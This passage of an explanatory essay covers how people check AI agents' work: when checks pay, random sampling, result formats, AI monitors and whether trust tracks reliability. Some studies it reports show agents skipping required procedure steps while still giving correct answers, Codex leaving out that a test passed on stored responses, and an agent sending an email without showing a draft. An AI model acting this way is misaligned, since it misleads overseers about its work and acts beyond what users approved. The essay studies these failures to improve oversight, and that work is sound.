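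Yang's post about the study, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes the shift only as a tendency in 1,000 matched sessions with at least one follow-up. People may not have become more careful. Someone using Search still has to carry out the task, so many of their follow-ups will be about the next step. With Computer, the steps are already done, so the obvious follow-ups are requests to check or extend the work.

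The records also cover only what people did within Perplexity's products, so they include requests for the agent to double-check a figure but not a user's own check against the original files. Checking the files is usually better, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its own work. In the data science study, the participants who asked for such reviews still missed the leakage.

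The records also don't measure how long checking takes. Yang and colleagues estimated that Computer cut the time for a task by 87%, but they assumed ten minutes of human oversight rather than measuring it. The users were early adopters. Perplexity also has an interest in the result, and three of the four authors work for the company, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

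### When is a check worth its cost?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims an agent's changes as making a cost-benefit decision. It cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the cost of an error was more obvious to them. A simple version of that decision is to check when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average value of the check.

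In the invoice example, one run in five contains a mistake, so p is 20%. Checking takes 10 minutes, which costs £5 if the clerk's time is worth £30 an hour. If the check finds 60% of mistakes and each one found avoids a £200 loss, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × £200, or £24. The table compares this with a case where less is at stake and one where the check is much weaker.

| Check | p | d | L | Worth | Cost | Pays? |
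|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 60% | £200 | £24 | £5 | Yes |
| Smaller loss | 20% | 60% | £30 | £3.60 | £5 | No |
| Weaker check | 20% | 15% | £200 | £6 | £5 | Barely |

The weaker check might be reading down the spreadsheet for ten minutes without opening any invoices. It takes as long as the original check but is worth a quarter as much. Better result formats can raise d or lower c. For instance, participants verified a web agent's answers faster with *HANSEL* (2026), a display that gives people evidence for those answers.

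L depends on when the check happens as well as how serious the error is. Finding a wrong match saves much less once the clerk has emailed a supplier about it.

The rule can also help people decide how thorough to be, but it is best applied to each additional piece of checking rather than to the whole check at once. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how workers use AI, in which each extra minute of checking adds less to the chance of finding an error. Suppose the clerk could spend 50 minutes comparing every row with its invoice and the bank list, at a cost of £25, and find 95% of mistakes. That check would be worth £38, so it passes the rule. But compared with the ten-minute check, the additional 40 minutes cost £20 and add only £14 of value. The clerk would do better to stop after ten minutes unless a mistake would cost more than about £286.

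Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers and their employers have different objectives, so a worker can act rationally and still do work that the employer considers worse. A clerk who is short of time and would not have to deal with an angry supplier may skip a check that the company would consider worth the time.

### Why people seldom know p or d

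People usually judge an agent by the errors they have found, but the number they find also depends on how well they check. Suppose a clerk has checked 100 spreadsheets and found mistakes in 12. If the checks catch 60% of faulty spreadsheets, about 20 of the 100 contained mistakes. If they catch only 15%, about 80 did. Without knowing what share the checks catch, the clerk cannot tell a fairly good agent from a very bad one.

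The chance of an error also varies between tasks and changes when the vendor updates the agent. A year of good results on ordinary invoices is weak evidence that the agent will handle its first batch in a foreign currency correctly.

To estimate d directly, people would have to know about the errors they missed. Their confidence is a poor guide to d. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display for checking an agent's answers, participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. A better method is to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. A colleague could alter ten rows across several spreadsheets, keep a list of the changes and count how many the clerk finds. Ten errors would give only a rough estimate, and it would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than the agent's own. The colleague would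 also have to correct any that the clerk missed.

Many decisions don't require precise estimates. If finding an error would save £10,000 and the check costs £5, the check is worth doing if it has more than a one in 2,000 chance of finding one. The clerk can therefore decide to confirm the bank details for a large payment without knowing the agent's error rate. Estimates matter more when the possible loss is modest and the check is slow, as with most of the 40 rows.

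### When to check a random sample

A random sample is useful when there are many similar items, no reason to suspect particular ones and no single error that would do serious harm. It can reveal widespread problems with a fraction of the work of checking everything. If five of the 40 rows are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 78% chance of including at least one. If only one row is wrong, the chance is 25%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether the agent is using a bad matching rule, but it would probably miss the one supplier who billed twice.

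Sampling also gives the clerk a better estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, because someone who checks only the rows that look odd will miss errors in the rows that look normal. Ten correct rows from one month are weak evidence of accuracy, since an agent that gets a quarter of its rows wrong would still produce ten correct ones about 6% of the time. If the clerk samples ten rows a month for a year and finds no errors in the 120 rows, the agent's error rate is probably below about 2.5%. This assumes that the clerk checks each sampled row against the invoice and the bank list and would recognise a mistake, and that the agent and the kind of invoice stay much the same over the year.

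For this spreadsheet, combining targeted and random checks makes more sense than using a random sample alone. Every month, the clerk could check the five awkward invoices, any unusually large payments, and a few of the remaining invoices chosen at random. If the entry for one of the random invoices is wrong, the clerk should find out why and look for other rows with the same problem, since the agent may have applied a bad rule many times. The clerk should also draw the sample from the folder of invoices rather than from the spreadsheet, because an invoice that the agent left out has no row to check.

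## Which result formats help people find errors?

A result format is the way an agent presents finished work to its supervisor, such as a bare answer, a list of steps, a summary with citations or a list of exceptions. A better format might help the invoice clerk find more mistakes in ten minutes of checking, or the same mistakes in five. Much of the direct evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's experimental agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

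### Errors that people missed with a full log

In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants the agent's usual display, which included a full action log and screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at once, as someone with several background runs might, and could correct the agent or try again. The researchers then checked what each person and the agent had produced together.

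One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one of the nine completed attempts was wrong. This was the order described earlier, in which the participant believed an incorrect log. In the second task, finding every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, five of ten attempts were wrong. The agent had usually not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, and a reader can't tell from a list of recipes that some are missing.

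The third task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

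These figures describe the finished work, so they don't show how many errors people caught along the way. Participants had a log for every task, so the study can't show how much the log helped. It does show why a log is hard to use after a background run. Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said that after missing something it was "hard for me to go back". Many looked at the final answer first and opened the log only if something seemed wrong, so a plausible estimate of a child's ticket price would not prompt them to open it.

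### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study compared three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick next to each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. In a task about the price of a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

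The researchers wrote these summaries by hand from real runs. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined they had set the tasks and come back to find them finished. With each summary, they judged three answers, two wrong and one right. They could also say they did not have enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The full log was always available. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

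| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

The flowchart probably did worst because it showed sensible steps but not whether the agent had carried them out properly. A box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent read the price on the official website or made it up. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." One participant thought the flowchart could expose an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

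With the specification, people instead had to compare the answer with what the task required. It could also show that the agent had failed to find something, which one participant said the other two summaries could not do. But some found it confusing to read a list of requirements without an account of what the agent did, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the log, or from the extra two minutes people spent on each answer.

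The tasks could also explain part of the difference, because each summary came with its own three tasks and the researchers did not balance the tasks for difficulty. Each summary had 23 judgments of wrong answers, so one especially hard task would have a large effect on its result.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which formats helped people find errors. On average, participants liked the full log least. Those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the log first, even though people in the first study had missed so much when using it. One participant pointed out that citations direct readers to the sources the agent used, so readers can confirm what the agent found but can't tell whether a better source would contradict it.

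### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The display in the third study combined the specification with the log. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the text and screenshot behind it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the new display and four with the ordinary log. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

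People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with only the log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, and that the small gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new display.

The new display did seem to save time. People who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average with it and 271 without it. To compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of individual results:

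g = J × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below one that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate such differences. For the time taken to find an error, the difference is −41.2 seconds, the standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds and J is about 0.97, so g is −0.65. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By that scale, the reduction in time was medium-sized, and the effect on accuracy, at 0.18, was just below small.

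The largest effect was on the confidence of people who had missed an error. Their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the log (g = 0.85). The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers had based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

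These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which is consistent with anything from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. The interval for accuracy, from −0.52 to 0.94, includes a large improvement. The interval for confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The time comparison uses 13 judgments per display and the confidence comparison uses 11. There were only 12 participants, so some must have contributed more than one judgment. The calculation treats all judgments as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

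Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which would have helped them with either display. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, so the display might help or hurt more when people check quickly. On the evidence so far, the display reduces the effort of a check (c in the checking rule) without raising the chance of finding an error (d).

### Checking the work as the agent builds it

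An agent can also let people inspect each step before it takes the next one. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* with PISTA, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. PISTA stops each time it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. A panel explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it uses and the cells it fills. The user can then ask a question, change the step or continue. If the user's change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

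Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals each did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet without stopping and then summarised what it had done. The tasks involved work such as calculating prices from a lookup table and removing duplicates. Each had five parts and was short enough to finish in 15 minutes.

Participants completed 53% of the parts with PISTA and 50% with the other version. They identified an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, or roughly one extra problem every three sessions. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. They also don't report how many problems there were to find, and their counts include problems that the software pointed out, so the counts don't show what share of the problems people found on their own. An agent that stops at each step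 also gives people more chances to object.

The evidence that people understood the work better with PISTA is stronger. Participants' explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.4 relevant details with PISTA and 2.9 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. Participants' corrections were shorter with PISTA, at about 13 words instead of 28, because they could refer to one step without restating the whole task.

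Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires taking part in the work, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the two versions differed in both what people saw and when they saw it. Participants without PISTA got a summary without a detailed explanation of each step. Separating the two effects would have required a third group that saw PISTA's explanations and formulas only after the agent had finished.

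That missing comparison matters most for background runs. PISTA waits for a click before it continues, so a clerk who started it and went to lunch would return to find it stopped at an early step. If it instead ran to the end and saved its explanations for later, the view of the formulas should still be useful, because checking one formula is easier than checking the 500 cells it fills. But only six of the 16 participants used that view.

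If the agent ran in the background, the clerk would lose the chance to correct a wrong matching rule before the agent applied it to 40 invoices. Some participants also found it easier to spot problems during the work because they expected a certain next step and could see when the agent departed from it. Someone reading the finished steps may be less likely to form such expectations, and may accept the steps because they look reasonable, as people did with the flowchart. With a background run, people would probably keep some of the improved understanding but lose most of the control.

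Being present could also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", although people completed about as much of the task with either version. Like Sidecar, the side chat for short waits, PISTA keeps people involved during time they would have had free if the agent had run in the background.

### Evidence that a check took place

An agent can give the right answer without doing the checks that should have led to it. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often this happens when agents follow written business procedures, such as those for classifying dangerous goods or handling complaints. They ran 15,475 trials with four AI models and 13 kinds of procedure.

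When the agent received the whole procedure at once and returned only an answer, it reached the correct answer without following the procedure in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model. On a business verification task, each model reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers this way. A reviewer who checked only whether those answers were correct would have found nothing wrong. But an agent that skips a check on an honest company may also skip it on a fraudulent one.

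The researchers then used software that released one step at a time and required a short record of each step before releasing the next. The share of trials in which the agent answered correctly without following the procedure fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The records also let people who know the business, but not necessarily AI, see where a run went wrong. In one customer service procedure, the records showed that the agent was deciding whether to escalate a case before considering whether it had been resolved. Working step by step had reduced accuracy on this procedure by 14 percentage points, and reordering the two decisions cut the loss to four points.

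Unlike the finished spreadsheet, a record like this could show the invoice clerk whether the agent had compared the bank details on each invoice with the company's supplier file.

The records have limits as evidence. Schabert and Peters counted a procedure as followed if the agent had used at least half of the expected tools, without checking the order or whether it had used the results. The three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when they worked step by step, and accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches because the agent could not look ahead. An agent will also follow a bad procedure. The researchers excluded a 14th procedure because its simulated barcode checker was faulty and following the instructions gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. They did not test whether people find more errors with the records.

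### Explanations that match what happened on screen

When an agent works by clicking through web pages, a supervisor may want to check that each click had the intended effect. A screen recording shows this but is slow to use. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people each looked for the problems in recordings of three failed runs. They took about 15 minutes each on average, or five minutes per run, although the agent typically needed less than three minutes to do such a task.

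ReUseIt replaces much of this viewing with checks at important moments. The agent first attempts a task many times, and the software turns its failures into conditions to check. For example, after the agent enters the number of passengers for a flight, the page should show that number. An AI model uses a screenshot to check whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent tries again up to three times. If the agent still fails, the user gets a notice explaining where and why the run failed, what the agent did and how to help.

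Nine people compared ReUseIt's notices with messages from two simpler versions of the agent. They rated how well the messages helped them understand problems and give guidance, and how little guidance the agent needed. For ReUseIt, 67% of the ratings were positive, compared with 41% and 15% for the simpler versions. These ratings are opinions from a small group, four of whom had taken part in the earlier study. The researchers did not measure whether the notices helped people find errors that the software had missed.

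One participant wanted a short summary first, with more detail on request, and a commentary that kept pace with changes on the screen. Another wanted to know what the agent had not done. For the clerk, the summary might be "39 invoices paid, one unpaid". Opening it would show the reason for each decision, and opening a reason would show the invoice next to the spreadsheet row.

Liu and colleagues did not test this layered format. It would help people confirm that a value had reached the right field, but the value could still be wrong. If the agent chooses the wrong payment number and types it correctly, a check of the screen will pass. ReUseIt's conditions also come from earlier failures, so a new kind of mistake may not violate any of them.

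### Hidden choices and unwanted changes

An agent may carry out every step correctly and still make a choice that its supervisor would have rejected. Sun and colleagues built software to flag these choices. It groups the agent's messages, actions and results by activity, so an AI monitor can describe a choice and point to the evidence for it.

In a test on five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex on its own never told the user about the main issue, but with the added software it did so every time. In one task, a test of an online service had passed by using stored responses, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. In another, a new method had scored higher than the old one, but the two had received unequal budgets for searching for a solution. Users who know about these issues can decide whether the result is still good enough for their purpose.

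The researchers selected these cases, so the results are weak evidence of how often the software would work. In a larger test on 100 real coding sessions, the best monitors using it cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, compared with 55% for the best monitors without it. A list of choices produced this way could therefore leave out many that matter. Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors rather than people, so their results also don't show how many of the listed choices a busy supervisor would read.

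The assumptions listed in Magentic-UI's specification serve the same purpose, and participants liked them. Two people in the second study used them to find errors. In the third study, two others worried that a short or empty list might be incomplete. For the clerk, an empty list would be weak evidence that the agent had not used a hidden rule, such as the two per cent tolerance mentioned earlier.

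A supervisor may also need to know whether the agent changed something it should have left alone. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a project briefing by a day, where the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change but a flight booking must stay the same. The paper's display, TaskVM, shows the values the user wants, the values that must not change and the applications' current values side by side. A separate AI model reads the current values from new screenshots, so the agent's own report that it has finished does not count as evidence.

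In an experiment, 37 people supervised recorded runs with both TaskVM and an ordinary chat. They answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with the chat, but only eight people answered such questions with both displays, and the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence was about 70% with either display, which was higher than the share of question sets they got entirely right by 13 percentage points with TaskVM and 26 with the chat. The smaller gap with TaskVM is more encouraging than the rise in misplaced confidence with Magentic-UI, but it is based on only about 20 sets of questions per display.

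People also reported more trust in the agent and more control over it with TaskVM, but their interventions were no more successful. Under each display, 12 of 35 interventions met the requirements at the point of intervention.

Yang and colleagues checked what applications showed on screen, but the same idea would work for saved files. Ordinary software could compare the clerk's folder before and after the run, and report that 40 rows in this month's spreadsheet had changed and last month's had not. That would quickly reveal overwritten figures, but not whether the 40 new entries were right.

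### Exception lists

Most rows in a typical spreadsheet are correct, so a list of only those that need attention can save a lot of time. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot*, describe how Chi Mei Medical Center, a hospital in Taiwan, did this with suppliers' invoices. Suppliers upload electronic invoices to a government website. While the hospital's auditors are out of the office, a software robot downloads the invoice data, compares it with the hospital's records and lists the mismatches in a spreadsheet. The auditors then check only those.

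Checking invoices is a good use of a background run because auditors had spent about a minute or more on each paper invoice and handled thousands. The robot also reads the data directly instead of scanning documents, which avoids misread digits. After the hospital introduced the new system, the number of paper invoices fell from 11,878 to 2,730, and staff costs fell from about 1.46 million to 1.31 million Taiwan dollars. The later cost is exactly 90% of the earlier one, so it may be an estimate.

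Cheng and colleagues do not report how many mismatches the robot missed, and the auditors could not tell from the list. Some errors would never appear on the list because they create no mismatch, such as the same wrong amount in both a supplier's invoice and the hospital's records. To estimate how many errors the list leaves out, the auditors would have to check a random sample of the invoices that the robot had passed.

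The problem is greater with an AI agent because it may guess. Suppose an agent gets five of the clerk's 40 rows wrong and flags five rows, only three of which are wrong. Even if the clerk checks every flagged row perfectly, two errors remain in the other 35. Checking ten of those 35 at random would give about a 50% chance of finding at least one error.

### The invoice result in three formats

The clerk's 40 invoices show how much the format can matter. Suppose the agent has handled 39 correctly but made one mistake. Invoices 31 and 32 are both for €480 from the same supplier, and the agent has marked both as paid, although the company has paid only one.

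The result might be reported as a bare total, "40 of 40 invoices matched, total €61,724," which looks complete. If the clerk adds up the payments on the bank list, they come to €61,240, which is €484 less. The clerk would then know that something needed attention, but not that the difference came from an unpaid €480 invoice and a €4 bank fee on another invoice.

In a full log, the mistake is spread across two entries. In the first, the agent opens invoice 31, finds payment 27 for the same amount to the same supplier, and marks the invoice as paid. In the next, it opens invoice 32, matches it to payment 27 again, and marks it as paid too. Each entry is reasonable by itself. A careful reader might notice that payment 27 appears twice, but payment 12 also appears twice, correctly, because it covers two invoices. The clerk would have to find the mistake among perhaps 200 lines.

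An exception list with sources and assumptions could look like this:

| Invoices | What needs attention | Agent's assumption | Sources to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 | One payment for two invoices | Payment 12 covers both | Both invoices, payment 12 |
| 22 | Payment is €4 short | The bank deducted a fee, so the invoice is settled | Invoice 22, payment 19 |
| 31 and 32 | Same supplier and amount, but only one payment of €480 | Payment 27 settles both | Both invoices, payment 27 |

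The last assumption is wrong, because one €480 payment cannot settle two €480 invoices. The clerk can see this before opening anything, and has five invoices to check instead of 40. In a note below the table, the agent should explain how it matched the other 35 and what it did not check, such as whether the suppliers' bank details were up to date.

The agent should not alone decide what goes on the list, because an agent that did not notice it had used payment 27 twice would leave that out. Simple software can compare the finished spreadsheet with the bank list and flag every payment that appears twice, every difference in amount and every invoice without a row. The clerk should still open a few of the other 35 invoices. If the agent misread an invoice total and wrote down the payment amount instead, the row would pass all these checks.

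## Does trust follow the agent's reliability?

If trust followed reliability, people would trust an agent more when it made fewer mistakes. To test this, researchers need to know how often the agent is wrong, how much people say they trust it and what they do with its work. Most studies measure only one or two of these. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which implies that a trust rating can't replace a record of what people do.

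### One agent, five tasks

People can trust the same agent with one task and not with another. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

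| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing files | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task for which the students' wish to approve the agent's work was higher than their trust in it. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought there should be a "guardrail" before the final step.

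High stakes alone don't explain the difference. The researchers considered the assignment check the most serious task, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. In the assignment check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open before submitting anything. The email couldn't be taken back once sent, and another person would read it. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't show whether the main problem with the email was that it was irreversible or that someone else would see it.

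Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without permission. The ratings support this only partly, because the email also had the lowest score for success, and some of the drop in trust may have been a response to the worse result. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the ratings.

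People can want to approve an action without thinking the agent is unreliable. The invoice clerk might believe that the agent gets 1% of spreadsheet rows and 1% of supplier emails wrong, and still ask to see only the emails, because a wrong email does more harm. Someone who wants to approve an action also won't necessarily read the draft carefully. Many of Yan's participants asked for approval prompts and then approved actions that went beyond the task.

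### What a trust rating leaves out

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about trust in unchecked work. Their 63 participants, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes. CoSLR is a system of AI agents that helps write systematic literature reviews, which are structured surveys of all the research on a question. It pauses for the user to approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report.

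Participants then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5. Nineteen people chose 1 or 2, 22 chose 3, and 22 chose 4 or 5.

The researchers warn that the rating records an attitude, so a high one does not show that someone would skip checks. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three that CoSLR already required. The researchers did not measure the quality of the summaries. An average of 3.02 would suggest too little trust if nearly all the summaries were accurate, and too much trust if many were wrong.

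People who expected CoSLR to save more time also tended to trust it more (a rank correlation of 0.30). Nobody had completed a full review with it, so their answers could not have been based on time actually saved. Islam and colleagues suggest that a generally favourable attitude to AI may explain both answers, though they can't confirm this from their data. To find out whether the trust was justified, the researchers would have needed to record which sources people opened before approving a summary and compare this with the errors in it.

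### Effort that people can see

People who can't easily judge the quality of work may instead judge how much effort seems to have gone into it. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) describes five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, in which people sometimes preferred a site that made them wait while it showed its work to one that returned identical results immediately.

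How much users valued the service depended more on the display of work than on the work itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, note that users in these experiments valued the service no more when it actually searched more sites. Users tended to value it less when they waited longer with the display running.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with AI answers. They used votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. If a chatbot had already answered a question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the stored one all at once. For 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

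Reliability can't explain that gap. Voters may have thought more work went into the gradual answer, or they may have found it easier to read, and the data can't separate these explanations. Answers written more slowly because of heavy demand were no more likely to win, so extra waiting alone did not help.

A pause before a chatbot replies can also make its answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting its reply. On a seven-point scale, people rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after the shortest wait and about 6.1 after the longer ones. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But the delay did not significantly affect how much people said they trusted the information,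 how often they sent prompts or how often they copied the answers. People may therefore find an answer more thoughtful without trusting it more or checking it less.

These studies used chatbots that answered while people waited. Someone who leaves an agent running in the background doesn't see it work, but may come back to a long log of searches and comparisons. Such a log could plausibly create the same impression of effort, although these experiments did not test that. A better display can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as it did among people who missed errors with Magentic-UI.

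A log is also weaker evidence of careful work than it may appear. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that an agent's account of its process is one of its outputs. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites research in which trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the AI's answer, rather than on the quality of its reasoning. So the clerk might find 200 lines about invoice matching convincing because they end in the expected total, even though the agent has matched payment 27 to two invoices.

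### Agents that assume they are trusted

Some agents require a great deal of trust before they have earned it. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used agents like these. Each did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

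When told to make slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to sign in to Google Slides. One participant, who had expected to see an outline first, objected, "You have not even given me anything yet". Another did not want to share their Google account details. A third lost confidence in the agent's holiday planning because it never asked what kind of room they wanted. The Google employees who wanted Team Agent to earn its autonomy had a similar complaint.

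Participants did not always blame the agent when it failed, so a failure did not necessarily give them a reason to trust it less. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One said the problem "could just be my own ignorance of the platform".

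However, participants' ratings did reflect some of the difference in performance. For making slides, Operator averaged 69.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, while Manus averaged 90.6. Websites frequently blocked Operator during this task. These ratings measure usability rather than trust, and they come from groups of 10 and 13 people. Participants were also generous even when a task failed, perhaps partly because agents were new to them. A first session is a poor guide to how much someone will trust an agent after months of seeing its mistakes.

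### When similar errors arrive together

Ericsson's experience with an older kind of automation shows how trust can fall and recover over a longer period. In *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022), Borg, Jonsson and colleagues studied a tool that uses machine learning to send bug reports to the team most likely to fix them. Some of the researchers had helped develop it. From April 2019, the tool assigned a report on its own if its confidence was high enough. It handled about 30% of reports this way, and 75% of those assignments were correct.

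One interviewee said that a new kind of problem could quickly damage trust. The tool might send five similar reports to the same wrong team within days, because its training data contained nothing like them. Engineers then asked why the company had the tool at all. During one period, the part of the organisation responsible for radio asked the developers to stop assigning reports to it automatically.

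The five reports were nearly the same case, so getting them all wrong is little more evidence about the tool's overall accuracy than one error would be. An engineer who treated the errors as independent would expect five in a row only about once in 1,000 times (0.25⁵), and would conclude that the tool's real accuracy was far below 75%. The errors are, however, strong evidence that the tool would also get a sixth report of the same kind wrong. The engineer could sensibly stop using the tool for those reports and keep it for the rest. Likewise, if a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent misreads the next five invoices, the clerk should check everything from that supplier but need not give up on the agent.

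Trust also depended on who had to deal with the errors. Teams working on low-level parts of the product received many wrongly assigned reports and found them hard to pass on, while teams working on high-level parts were more positive about the tool. Borg and colleagues report that the manual process had also been about 75% accurate. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people still handled the reports that the tool couldn't assign with confidence. Still, engineers seem to have minded the tool's errors for reasons other than their number. One said that "you just cannot fight a machine" and that there was no person to contact after a wrong assignment.

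Even some of the sceptics came to trust the tool more over time. The interviews suggest that people gradually learned what it was good and bad at. But the interviews rely on memory, and they don't show whether each team's trust came to match the tool's accuracy on that team's reports.

### More approvals and fewer comments

Code reviews record what people did over several months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people on public projects between January and July 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.

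Between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. This fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its actions automatically, but here the same people changed over time. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving.

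In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by agents rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for those written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about all code. The agents' later pull requests were not noticeably smaller, so a drop in size does not explain the rise.

The change could be justified learning. The main agents in the study all received updates during 2025, and reviewers may have noticed the code getting better. Some may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. But the change could also be complacency, with reviewers getting used to acceptable code and no longer looking closely.

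Yu and colleagues favour complacency as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reviewers often comment to ask for a change, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

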